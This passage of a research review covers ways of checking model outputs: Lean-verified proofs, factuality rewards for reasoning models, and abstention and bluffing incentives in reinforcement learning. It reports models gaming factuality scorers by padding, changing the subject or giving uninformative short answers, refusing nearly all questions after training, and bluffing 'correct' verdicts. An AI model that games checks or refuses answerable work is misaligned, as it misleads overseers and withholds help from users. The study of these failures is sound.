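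The table gives the average of two percentages: faithful versions accepted and defective versions caught. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares requirement and formal version | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

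Most of the improvement over the middle row comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the share of defective statements caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. For someone about to rely on a proof, fewer false alarms don't make up for missing more defects. In tests with other models, where the comparing model also saw the formal version, the advantage was smaller for stronger models and almost zero for the strongest. Most of the defects are deliberate edits, such as a changed number or a reversed claim, and a misunderstanding between a client and a programmer may be harder to spot.

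### Proofs that don't require trust in the model

A recent mathematical result shows how much a reader gains when the statement is right. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it using two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants are quick to compute even for large tables. VP is the class of formulas that can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains VP as well as the permanent, and the theorem is that the two classes differ.

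Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the paper has 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines. No mathematician had read the whole proof when Anthropic released it. A few hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean. Hardly anyone will read all of this, and nobody has to once Lean has checked it.

People have to read the theorem itself. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem has lost a condition or changed a definition. Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", so one thing to check is how the formal theorem handles fields where 1 + 1 = 0. A field is a number system with the usual four operations. When 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal theorem that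 the permanent is hard over every field would therefore be false. The theorem has to refer to the classes themselves or use another formula for those fields.

Good documentation makes this reading manageable. A file for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 lists twelve formal statements with their locations and assumptions. A reader can check those instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Lean's public leaderboard divides the work in the same way, with new problems going through review and comparator checking the solutions automatically. The formal version can also correct an announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the material OpenAI published in September for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was narrower than the original announcement.

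In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that a space can match the four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching but not under smooth changes. Six papers, totalling about 465 pages, give two arguments for the existence of such "exotic" spheres. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, according to a build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof might have problems.

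These releases are not a controlled experiment, and the companies chose what to publish, so they don't show how often the same models write incorrect unchecked proofs or whether training with Lean made the models more careful. They do show how specialists treat checked and unchecked work from the same source. The Lean proof of the exotic sphere follows only one of the two arguments. The other builds on methods that Kim Morrison helped to develop as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison welcomes the result but jokes that, without a Lean proof, the second argument may be "nonsense". Morrison has started a public project to write that Lean proof and invited readers to contribute using their own AIs.

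## Training studies on factual questions

Lean can check a proof using only the proof, the definitions and the rules, but answers to factual questions can't be checked this way. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives "What was the horse's name in Dances with Wolves?" as a typical training question. The answer, Cisco, can't be worked out from the question, so a model has to recall it, and there are no steps to verify. A program can only compare the name with a document, which may be missing, out of date or wrong.

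Even with an answer key, factual answers are harder to check than mathematical ones. One question in TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, is which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two, and the key gives "Abode of Peace". Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that this is another name for Brunei, so a program looking for an exact match would mark "Brunei" wrong. Many studies therefore use a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

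### What thinking does to recall

Some models can answer either directly or after writing a trace, so researchers can see what the trace changes. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on TriviaQA for five sizes of Qwen3. The table shows results for three of the sizes, as percentages of all questions.

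| Model size | Right both ways | Right only with thinking | Right only without thinking | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.3 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 63.0 |
| 8B | 44.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 36.1 |
| 32B | 54.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 28.6 |

Thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, but with thinking, the model missed one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The traces for those missed questions often contain phrases like "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes in both directions may be chance, since a model that is unsure of a fact can answer differently from one run to the next.

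Thinking helps models answer factual questions even when there is nothing to derive, mostly by giving them access to knowledge they already have. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, and stating related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. When the related facts are false, the final answer is less likely to be right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't state directly, and at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

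Tests on other recent models also give mixed results. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied text carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates moved in the same directions. Errors on the second kind of question may have risen because a longer trace leaves more room for plausible but invented intermediate events.

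*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models made up answers more often than other models, but longer reasoning didn't make this worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made up answers less often at its medium setting than at its low one, though it often ran out of space at the higher settings. If longer traces aren't the cause, it may be how developers train these models.

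### The dispute over reasoning training

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), six reasoning models all hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts on three tests. The reasoning models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long traces from DeepSeek-R1.

Yao and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how the models were trained. Four models that had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning were more accurate than their counterparts, by 2 to 4 points on TriviaQA and 1 to 5 points on SimpleQA, a harder set of short questions. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage usually lowered accuracy, and one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Supervised training alone lowered the average score on the two tests by 0.4 to 9.6 points for all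 five models they checked.

The two studies compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and got opposite results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also compared these models, measuring the share of claims in long answers that had support on the web.

| Test | What the score counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct short answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
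| TriviaQA | Correct short answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers where people often believe something false | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval | Correct choices between a true and a false answer | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers to questions in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| Six sets of long answers | Claims with support | 55.0% | 44.7% |

R1 was better at recalling a single fact and worse at everything else in the table. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to measure. Accuracy on short questions also gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer, so a model that attempts more questions can become more accurate while making more false claims.

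Neither study isolates the effect of training. Guessing between HaluEval's two answers would score about 50%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why a small model trained on R1's traces scored 11.6% in Li and Ng's results. The model probably failed to give a usable verdict on many questions, which is a different fault from getting facts wrong. In the same results, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, against the general trend. Yao's figures for Qwen3-32B compare one model with thinking on and off, so they show the effect of a trace rather than of training.

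Yao and colleagues also looked at how the models went wrong. Models given only one of the two training stages tended to repeat the same flawed idea in different words, and those trained only by reinforcement learning also often gave an answer that didn't match their own trace. In both single-stage groups, internal activations contained less information about whether an answer was likely to be right. A model that has lost this information will have trouble being honest about its uncertainty.

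A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but concludes that the question is still open for models that went through both training stages.

### How a right answer can teach a false fact

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested a more specific way that reasoning training could do harm. In their example, a model says in its trace that Mount Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres high, retracts both claims, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Because the final answer is right, an outcome reward reinforces the false claims too, just as it reinforces invalid steps in a logic puzzle.

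A model that has learned a false claim about the world, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona, can repeat it whenever the subject comes up, whereas a false statement about one puzzle has little bearing on another because the premises change from one problem to the next.

The researchers used GRPO to train six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from the OLMo family, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY asks about articles and short books, which the models first studied in an extra round of training. For each question with both right and wrong attempts, GPT-4.1-mini picked a false statement from the trace of a correct attempt. It found false statements by checking them against the original story or web pages.

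To measure whether a model had absorbed a false statement, they turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one option and three plausible alternatives. They put this question to saved copies of the model from different points in training and calculated

```
memorization = average rate of choosing the false statement after the update
             − rate of choosing it just before the update
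```

If a model chose such statements 30% of the time before the updates that rewarded them and 35% afterwards, the score would be 5 points. As a control, the researchers collected false statements from the models' traces on questions that were never used in training. If reinforcement learning only made the models more confident in whatever they already tended to say, they would choose these statements more often too.

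| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded attempts in training | +5.66 | +4.01 | +4.83 |
| Questions not used in training | +0.47 | −0.13 | +0.17 |

All six models memorized rewarded falsehoods on both datasets, with scores from 3.2 to 6.9 points. Besides choosing these falsehoods in a test, the models became more likely to write them when given the original question. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their traces contained a falsehood, depending on the model and dataset.

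On TriviaQA, the models memorized retracted falsehoods nearly as strongly as unretracted ones, with an average gap of less than 0.1 points. Backtracking helps with a maths problem because the model can abandon a wrong approach before it affects the answer. But the training update still makes the abandoned text more likely, and in TriviaQA that text is a false claim.

Training on hard questions did the most damage, probably because GRPO gives a right answer a larger advantage when few of the other attempts are right. A false statement that accompanies a rare right answer is therefore reinforced much more strongly. Developers often favour hard problems because models learn the most from them, but this may be the wrong choice for recall questions.

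The researchers then replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above". After training that rewarded the falsehood, models correctly chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the largest drop, from 41.6% to 24.0% on QuALITY. False statements from the unused questions showed no consistent change.

The effect also persisted through a second pass over the training data, and a common penalty for moving far from the starting model reduced the memorization score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points. Accuracy on new questions rose over the two passes, by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA, so the run would have looked successful to a developer who tracked only accuracy.

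The control uses false statements about different questions, so it can't fully separate the effect of rewarding a false statement from other effects of training on its question. Falsehoods from low-scoring attempts at the same questions would be a closer comparison. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones may write fewer falsehoods.

As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues put direct answers and answers with thinking in the same GRPO group. Suppose 3 of 4 direct answers are right, but only 1 of 4 answers with thinking is. If the answers with thinking were grouped alone, the right one would get an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. In the mixed group the mean reward is 0.5, so these become +0.5 and −0.5, and training discourages thinking on that question. Wang and colleagues report better results on six factual tests, but the reward still doesn't depend on the content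 of the trace.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead checked the statements themselves in long answers, using an automatic method called VeriScore. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, a search engine finds web pages about each claim, and a language model decides whether the pages support it. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which was far too slow for reinforcement learning, so they reduced the time to under five seconds.

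The simplest reward is the share of claims that are supported. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are supported, the score is F/(T + 1), where the extra 1 avoids dividing by zero. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.91. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores 0.78, although it gives the reader four times as many supported claims. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving claims out.

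It can also change the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage both habits, the researchers added two terms:

```
reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if better than the original model's answer, else 0)
```

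The second term rewards detail, and with λ at 0.1 it makes the total rewards for the two answers above almost equal, at 1.15 and 1.16. For the last term, a language model compares the answer with one from the model before training. The table shows how different versions of the reward affected Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

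| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In these runs, padding was a bigger problem than brevity. Rewarding support and detail together produced the highest share of supported claims but the answers GPT-4o rated lowest, because the model padded them with true but general statements. Supervised training on the best-supported answers did shorten the model's answers, and it cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. The researchers recommend the version that drops the detail term and keeps the comparison. That version raised the share of supported claims by 23.1 points.

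Nobody checked these answers by hand, which would have cost about $4 per answer. The final evaluation also used VeriScore, in its original form, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts.

### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graded score with a pass or fail. Its method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, finds passages related to an answer in a stored set of web pages and uses a language model to check whether anything in the answer contradicts them. The reward is 0 if the check finds any contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

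Under the pass-or-fail rule, a model can't raise the score of a partly false answer by padding it with true claims. If an answer has 8 true claims and 2 false ones, 80% of its claims are right, and adding 10 irrelevant true claims would raise that to 90%. The pass-or-fail rule scores both versions 0. The table compares the two kinds of reward on Qwen3-8B. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model judges the general quality of answers.

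| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The relative cuts are 39.3% for long answers and 54.4% for short ones. On long answers, the all-or-nothing reward was only 3 points better than the graded one, and its main advantage was preserving answer quality. Much of its lead on short questions comes from counting "I don't know" as a pass. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed.

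For biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped most of its false claims, though about five remained per biography on average.

The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a theoretical argument for why quality survives. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the best possible solution to that trade-off has a simple form:

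```
new probability of an answer  ∝  old probability · exp(reward / β)
```

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With only two possible rewards, training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. If the starting model was twice as likely to give one passing answer as another, the trained model is too. A graded reward raises the probability of some passing answers more than others, so training keeps favouring whatever style scores highest.

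The paper's lay summary goes too far in saying that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are long and 20% are short, and that 10% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones are error-free. Then 8% of all its answers are long and error-free, and 18% are short and error-free. If training removes every answer that contains an error, 69% of the remaining answers are short, up from 20%, even though the ratio of long to short among error-free answers hasn't changed.

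When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.001 in one test, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. So the all-or-nothing rule discourages padding by itself but needs a strong enough penalty to prevent uninformative brevity. Quality still dropped when the researchers turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold, so making a score binary isn't enough. The all-or-nothing rule seems to work because it judges the whole answer at once and allows no errors.

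### Checking the facts in a trace

Both methods check the final answer. If training also rewards false statements in the trace, as Atmakuru and Goyal found, it makes sense to check the trace too.

KnowRL splits the trace into individual facts and checks each against Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 2 points regardless of the trace. A wrong answer loses 1 point but can earn back up to 1 point for supported facts in the trace, with the full point for 15 or more. A separate reward covers formatting. This design doesn't solve the problem, because a correct answer still gets the full 2 points when the trace places Everest in Arizona. False facts also carry no penalty when the answer is wrong.

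Ren and colleagues found small gains. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces from 1.9% to 4.6% on SimpleQA, but ordinary supervised training on more of R1's traces reached 4.1%. The other model they tried got slightly worse on SimpleQA and better on a Chinese version. The method mostly failed to help without some supervised training first.

In Li and Ng's method, FSPO, a program compares each sentence of the trace with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. If a sentence in a successful attempt contradicts the passages, its tokens get a negative advantage instead of a positive one, while the tokens of a supported sentence in a failed attempt get a positive one. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on maths problems and questions that combine several facts raised its score from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. The starting model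 scored below chance on HaluEval, so part of that gain may simply come from learning to give a verdict. But FSPO also beat two versions of GRPO trained on the same data, one that rewarded only answers and one that averaged the sentence scores into a single reward.

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, describe CorVer, a method of checking sentences that takes much less computation. A small model picks out a sentence's subject and object, and a program counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. CorVer does not check whether the sentence is true. The sentence gets −0.3 if the words never appear near each other, −0.1 if they do 1 to 4 times, 0 for 5 to 19 times, and +0.1 for 20 or more. These amounts are small compared with the reward for the final answer, which is +2 if right and −1 if wrong.

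The count is a rough guide to whether a sentence is correct. People checked 700 sentences and found that 23% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Yet accuracy improved for all six models tested (3 to 14 billion parameters) on all five question sets. The most useful evidence comes from removing parts of the method, as shown here for Llama-3.1-8B.

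| Reward | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.9% | 40.7% | 28.9% |
| Answer and format only | 71.3% | 45.9% | 34.6% |
| Sentence scores averaged over the reply | 72.9% | 46.3% | 34.9% |
| Each sentence scored separately | 76.5% | 48.3% | 35.3% |

Averaging the scores added little, but attaching each score to its own sentence added 5 points on TriviaQA. Attaching scores this way made hardly any difference on PopQA, where nearly all of the gain came from the ordinary outcome reward. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

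Fan and colleagues also retrained models with KnowRL and FSPO. KnowRL lowered each of the four models' average accuracy, while FSPO lowered it for two and raised it slightly for the other two. They had to use settings that needed less compute for both methods, so these results reflect the methods' compute demands more than how well either can perform at its best.

Models can also game CorVer. When the researchers scored each sentence by its least familiar pair of names, the model cut its replies to about a quarter of their usual length and its accuracy fell. CorVer also penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so it doesn't encourage a model to admit ignorance. The Qwen3 models got more questions right but became much less likely to refuse.

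### Agreement with sources

Giving each step its own reward is the method that transfers best from logic to factual questions. FSPO and CorVer both did better when the reward or penalty for a sentence applied only to that sentence's tokens, much as PROOF-R1 did with formal steps. However, a sentence that passes one of these factual checks has only been found to agree with some documents, so it lacks the guarantee of a valid proof step, which stays valid.

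CorVer's check is the weakest because it doesn't test the claimed relationship between the two things a sentence names. A sentence that calls a film's lead actor its director would pass if Wikipedia often mentions the actor and the film together. The method also helps least with obscure subjects. For a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy rose by 9.0 points on the most popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 3.7 points on the rarest quarter.

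Checks that compare claims with documents need a rule for claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. VeriScore counts a claim against the model if the search finds no support, so it can penalize a true statement that nobody has put online. The all-or-nothing reward penalizes only contradictions, so a made-up detail passes if the stored pages don't mention the subject. In the small rule problem, a complete list of what followed from the facts could prove that p4 wasn't derivable. No such list exists for facts about the world, so the lack of a supporting document proves very little about whether a claim is true.

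Documents also go out of date. KnowRL checks facts against a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, so a model gets no credit for correctly naming a head of government elected since then. If Wikipedia has a date wrong, a model can get credit for repeating the error. The tests used to measure success have much the same limits, since most compare answers with web pages, Wikipedia or a fixed answer key.

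## Experiments where only one of two verdicts can be checked

A program can compare an answer with a document or an answer key, but it can't check whether a model that said "I don't know" could have answered correctly. A reward for abstention therefore has to give every "I don't know" the same score, much as the all-or-nothing factual reward passed any reply that no document contradicted. Judging software involves a similar gap, since a short certificate can prove that a program has a bug but not that it is correct. What a model learns in these cases depends heavily on how the reward for the verdict that can't be checked compares with the reward for the one that can.

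### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns it on average

```
q − c · (1 − q)
```

This is positive exactly when q is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. When c = 0 the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess does better than admitting ignorance.

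Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why false statements survive the later stages of training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", along with a penalty for wrong answers that makes following the instruction the best policy. For a threshold of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). (Their text gives 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every threshold, it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold.

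The calculation identifies the best policy for a model that accurately estimates its own chances of success, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether training leads to that policy.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the simplest version, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two open models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this reward with an ordinary one that also gives −1 for abstaining. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B replied to the test questions, with and without retrieved documents.

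| Documents | Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | Three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| No | No training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Right or wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-valued | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Training with the ordinary reward practically eliminated "I don't know" answers. With documents, the three-valued reward halved the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the ordinary reward answered nearly all of them wrong.

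The main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which rose from 5.3 to 37.2 points with documents. Training rewards the same quantity, so the measure favours the method. Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstention, which raises the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile from 50% to 75%. That run scored 34.7 points, and they concluded that abstention should earn zero. But if users also valued an "I don't know" at half a point, that run would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for abstention depends on how harmful a wrong answer is to the user.

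The bar also didn't transfer perfectly to other questions. On MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts, the model without documents answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. Only about a third of its attempts were right, below the 50% needed to justify answering. It did better on grade-school maths, getting 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. An older method, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it can't answer, made the same model refuse 91% of the maths problems.

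### Refusing everything

A similar reward can teach a model to stop answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tested it on 500 new questions that it could nearly always answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

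The hard questions caused the model to stop answering. In a control, the researchers kept them in the training set but removed their effect on the reward, and the model went on answering. The same weights determine whether the model answers any question, so training it strongly to abstain on hard questions also makes it more likely to abstain on easy ones.

One might expect the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to stop this. But if a is the probability of answering, the combined push on the model's willingness to answer is

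```
a · (1 − a) · (average score from answering − β · drift)
```

Here β is again the penalty's strength, and drift is the change in the log-odds of answering, which is negative if the model has become more reluctant to answer. The product of the first two factors falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so the reward for answering easy questions and the pull back towards the starting model both weaken as a falls. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only that curve will think training is going well.

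In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the same collapse took ten steps. The recovery took more than 6,000, and few developers would train that long.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If only one of 8 sampled replies is an answer and the rest are "I don't know", that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of c. A developer who sets c = 3 to get a 75% bar is then training towards a 50% bar. TruthRL used c = 1, for which the bar is 50% anyway. When given documents, its Llama model also gave more right answers than wrong ones before training. Che and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why TruthRL avoided the collapse.

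*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a small network that moves through a maze. The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for an error, and an amount in between for retreating to a nearby safe square. When the reward for retreating was 0.4, GRPO soon produced a network that always retreated. With another standard algorithm, the network stopped retreating when the reward was 0.1 and always retreated when it was 0.3 or more.

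Their method, GracefulRL, makes rare successes count for more. A success earns (1 − c) divided by the number of successes in the group, where c is now the payment for falling back. Successes and fallbacks also share c equally. Take a group of 8 attempts with c = 0.5, and leave out a small smoothing constant:

| Outcome | Attempts | Ordinary advantage | GracefulRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.56 | +0.46 |
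| Fallback | 5 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Error | 2 | −0.44 | −0.13 |

The ordinary reward makes falling back more likely even though at least one attempt in the group succeeded, whereas GracefulRL makes it slightly less likely. If no attempt had succeeded, GracefulRL would still have favoured fallbacks over errors.

On AIME, a maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At most 21% of the answers had been right to begin with, so the cautious model must have abstained on nearly three quarters of the problems, which is sensible when most of them are too hard for it.

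### Stating confidence and applying the bar later

Another way to avoid the collapse is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence. Software can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adopted this method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* after a more direct approach failed. They had first trained Qwen3-4B with a random confidence threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty, as Kalai's proposal suggests. The model hardly adjusted to the stated threshold, and it refused too often even when the prompt allowed any guess.

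Their replacement averages the reward over all possible bars. If the model states confidence p, the result is

```
right answer:   2p − p²
wrong answer:      − p²
```

A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if it states 0.3, and −0.27 if it states 0.9. Its average score is always highest when it states its true chance of being right, q. That score is q², so getting better at the problems still raises it. Damani and colleagues used the same rule in the experiment that reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03.

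The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The ranking score is the chance that a random right answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns give the number of right answers per wrong answer, first when the model answers everything and then averaged over all bars.

| Model | Accuracy | Ranking score | Answering everything | With a bar |
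|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 38.5% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 2.13 | 2.61 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that their small model gained more from the bar than GPT-5 did (0.806 against 0.207 on a logarithmic scale). The last column, which follows from those gains, shows that GPT-5 still gave more right answers per wrong one. The gains reflect how well each model identified which answers to withhold. The small model was clearly better at this, though GPT-5 had only a prompt asking for its confidence.

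The skill partly carried over from maths to facts. On SimpleQA, where the small model got only 5.8% of questions right, its ranking score rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70 after. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the model was still very overconfident, since an error of 0.46 implies that its average stated confidence was around 50% when nearly all its answers were wrong.

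Che and colleagues also recommend training confidence and applying the bar afterwards. In their experiments, this raised both accuracy and the share of questions the system answered, though they read the confidence from the model's activations instead of its text. Arora and colleagues found the opposite ranking on maths problems, where GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than confidence training with a bar. They also got one model to follow five levels of caution in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", where Wu's model had ignored a numerical bar. The two studies used different prompts, starting models and training objectives, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

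### Bugs that need a counterexample

When a model can abstain, abstaining is the unchecked reply. It is also the safe one, and developers want the model to choose it when in doubt. Bottman and Oblomkov studied rewards where the unchecked reply is a bluff. In their main practical example, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. The following function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, given the first term and the difference between consecutive terms.

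```
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    return a + (n - 2) * d     # should be n - 1
```

If the model answers BUGGY, it has to supply an input on which the function fails. For the input (1, 5, 2), the correct function returns 9 and this one returns 7, so a checker accepts the input as a counterexample and the model gets a reward of r. If the counterexample fails, the model gets no reward. If the model answers CORRECT, it gets b without any check. The researchers chose not to run hidden tests on these functions, so that every buggy function represents one whose bug the tests miss.

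Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy function, CORRECT earns b for certain, and an attempt at a counterexample earns p·r on average. Suppose k of the n replies in a GRPO group say CORRECT and the rest attempt a counterexample. Then the average advantages are

```
bluff:     (n − k)/n · (b − p·r)
attempt:         k/n · (p·r − b)
```

Whatever the mixture, training favours the attempt if its average reward, p·r, is larger than the reward for a bluff, b, and favours the bluff if it is smaller. The baseline prediction is therefore that the model stays honest when pr/b is greater than 1. One of the two code models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder, had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With b = 1, r has to exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36, for training to favour the attempt. If r is 1.2, the average reward for an attempt is 0.88, so training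 favours the bluff even though a successful attempt is rewarded more.

The abstention rule is a special case of the condition pr/b > 1. Adding c to every reward makes "I don't know" worth c and a right answer worth 1 + c, so the condition becomes p > c/(1 + c). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right 70% of the time, which puts the critical penalty c at about 2.3. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of the problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

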